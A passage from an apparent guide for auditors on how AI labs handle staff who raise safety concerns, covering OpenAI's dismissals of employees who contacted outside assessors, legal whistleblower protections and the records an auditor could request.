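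The line is harder to apply when someone has also raised concerns internally. Korbak says he told colleagues that METR might not get enough access, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Section 1107.1 might protect such conversations if they were with a listed recipient and about a specific and substantial danger, but a general argument about future model designs may not qualify. If a court found that a protected conversation contributed to someone's dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the outside disclosure anyway.

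OpenAI's policy also classes taking documents outside the company's IT system as theft, "unless protected by law". The exception matters to someone who saves a test result as evidence for a regulator. An auditor should check whether the lab has ever disciplined a reporter for keeping copies and, if so, whether a lawyer considered the exception first.

This line remains even with the new outside assessors. Under its agreement, Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee can therefore inform an assessor but can't count on the assessor to make her warning public.

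### What an auditor could check

An auditor doesn't have to decide who was right about the OpenAI dismissals to test how the company reached them. The disputed points leave records:

| Disputed point | Evidence to obtain |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI authorise the contact with Greenblatt? | The approval, its date and the subjects it covered |
| Was there a clear rule against Signal? | Guidance in force that summer, and proof that the three had received it |
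| Did OpenAI treat others in the same way? | What happened to other staff who used Signal with outside researchers |
| Did Wang try to give up her email access? | Her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive |
| Did the reasons stay the same? | Notes of the dismissal meetings, the termination files and the public statements |
| Did a safety concern affect the decision? | The names of the decision-makers, their messages, and any earlier disagreement with the three |

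Suppose the records of a similar case at Larkfield show that 20 people used Signal to message outside researchers and the lab dismissed only the three who had criticised a release. The auditor should report this difference in treatment and ask for an explanation. The difference would not prove retaliation, because the three might have shared more sensitive material. If messages have disappeared, the auditor can't assume that they contained secrets or were harmless. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, while an investigator may see them as concealment.

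A lab's search for a leak can also expose people who used its speak-up channel. If the lab searches personal phones, it may find a message to the Attorney General or a draft of an anonymous report. The auditor should ask who examined each phone, what they searched for and what they copied. A lab could have an outside lawyer search only for the leaked material and withhold everything else from the company.

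The auditor needs to check separately how the dismissals affected other staff, whatever the findings on the dismissals themselves. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The auditor can compare named reports, recorded objections in launch reviews and requests to consult outside experts in the three months before and after the news, and interview staff about any change.

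The lab can reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may share, with whom and through which tools. Anthropic did part of this when, according to the Hindustan Times article, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. Staff still need a named person who can quickly answer questions about such a rule, because it may be unclear whether an argument like Balesni's, about which architectures companies should avoid, counts as information about model architectures.
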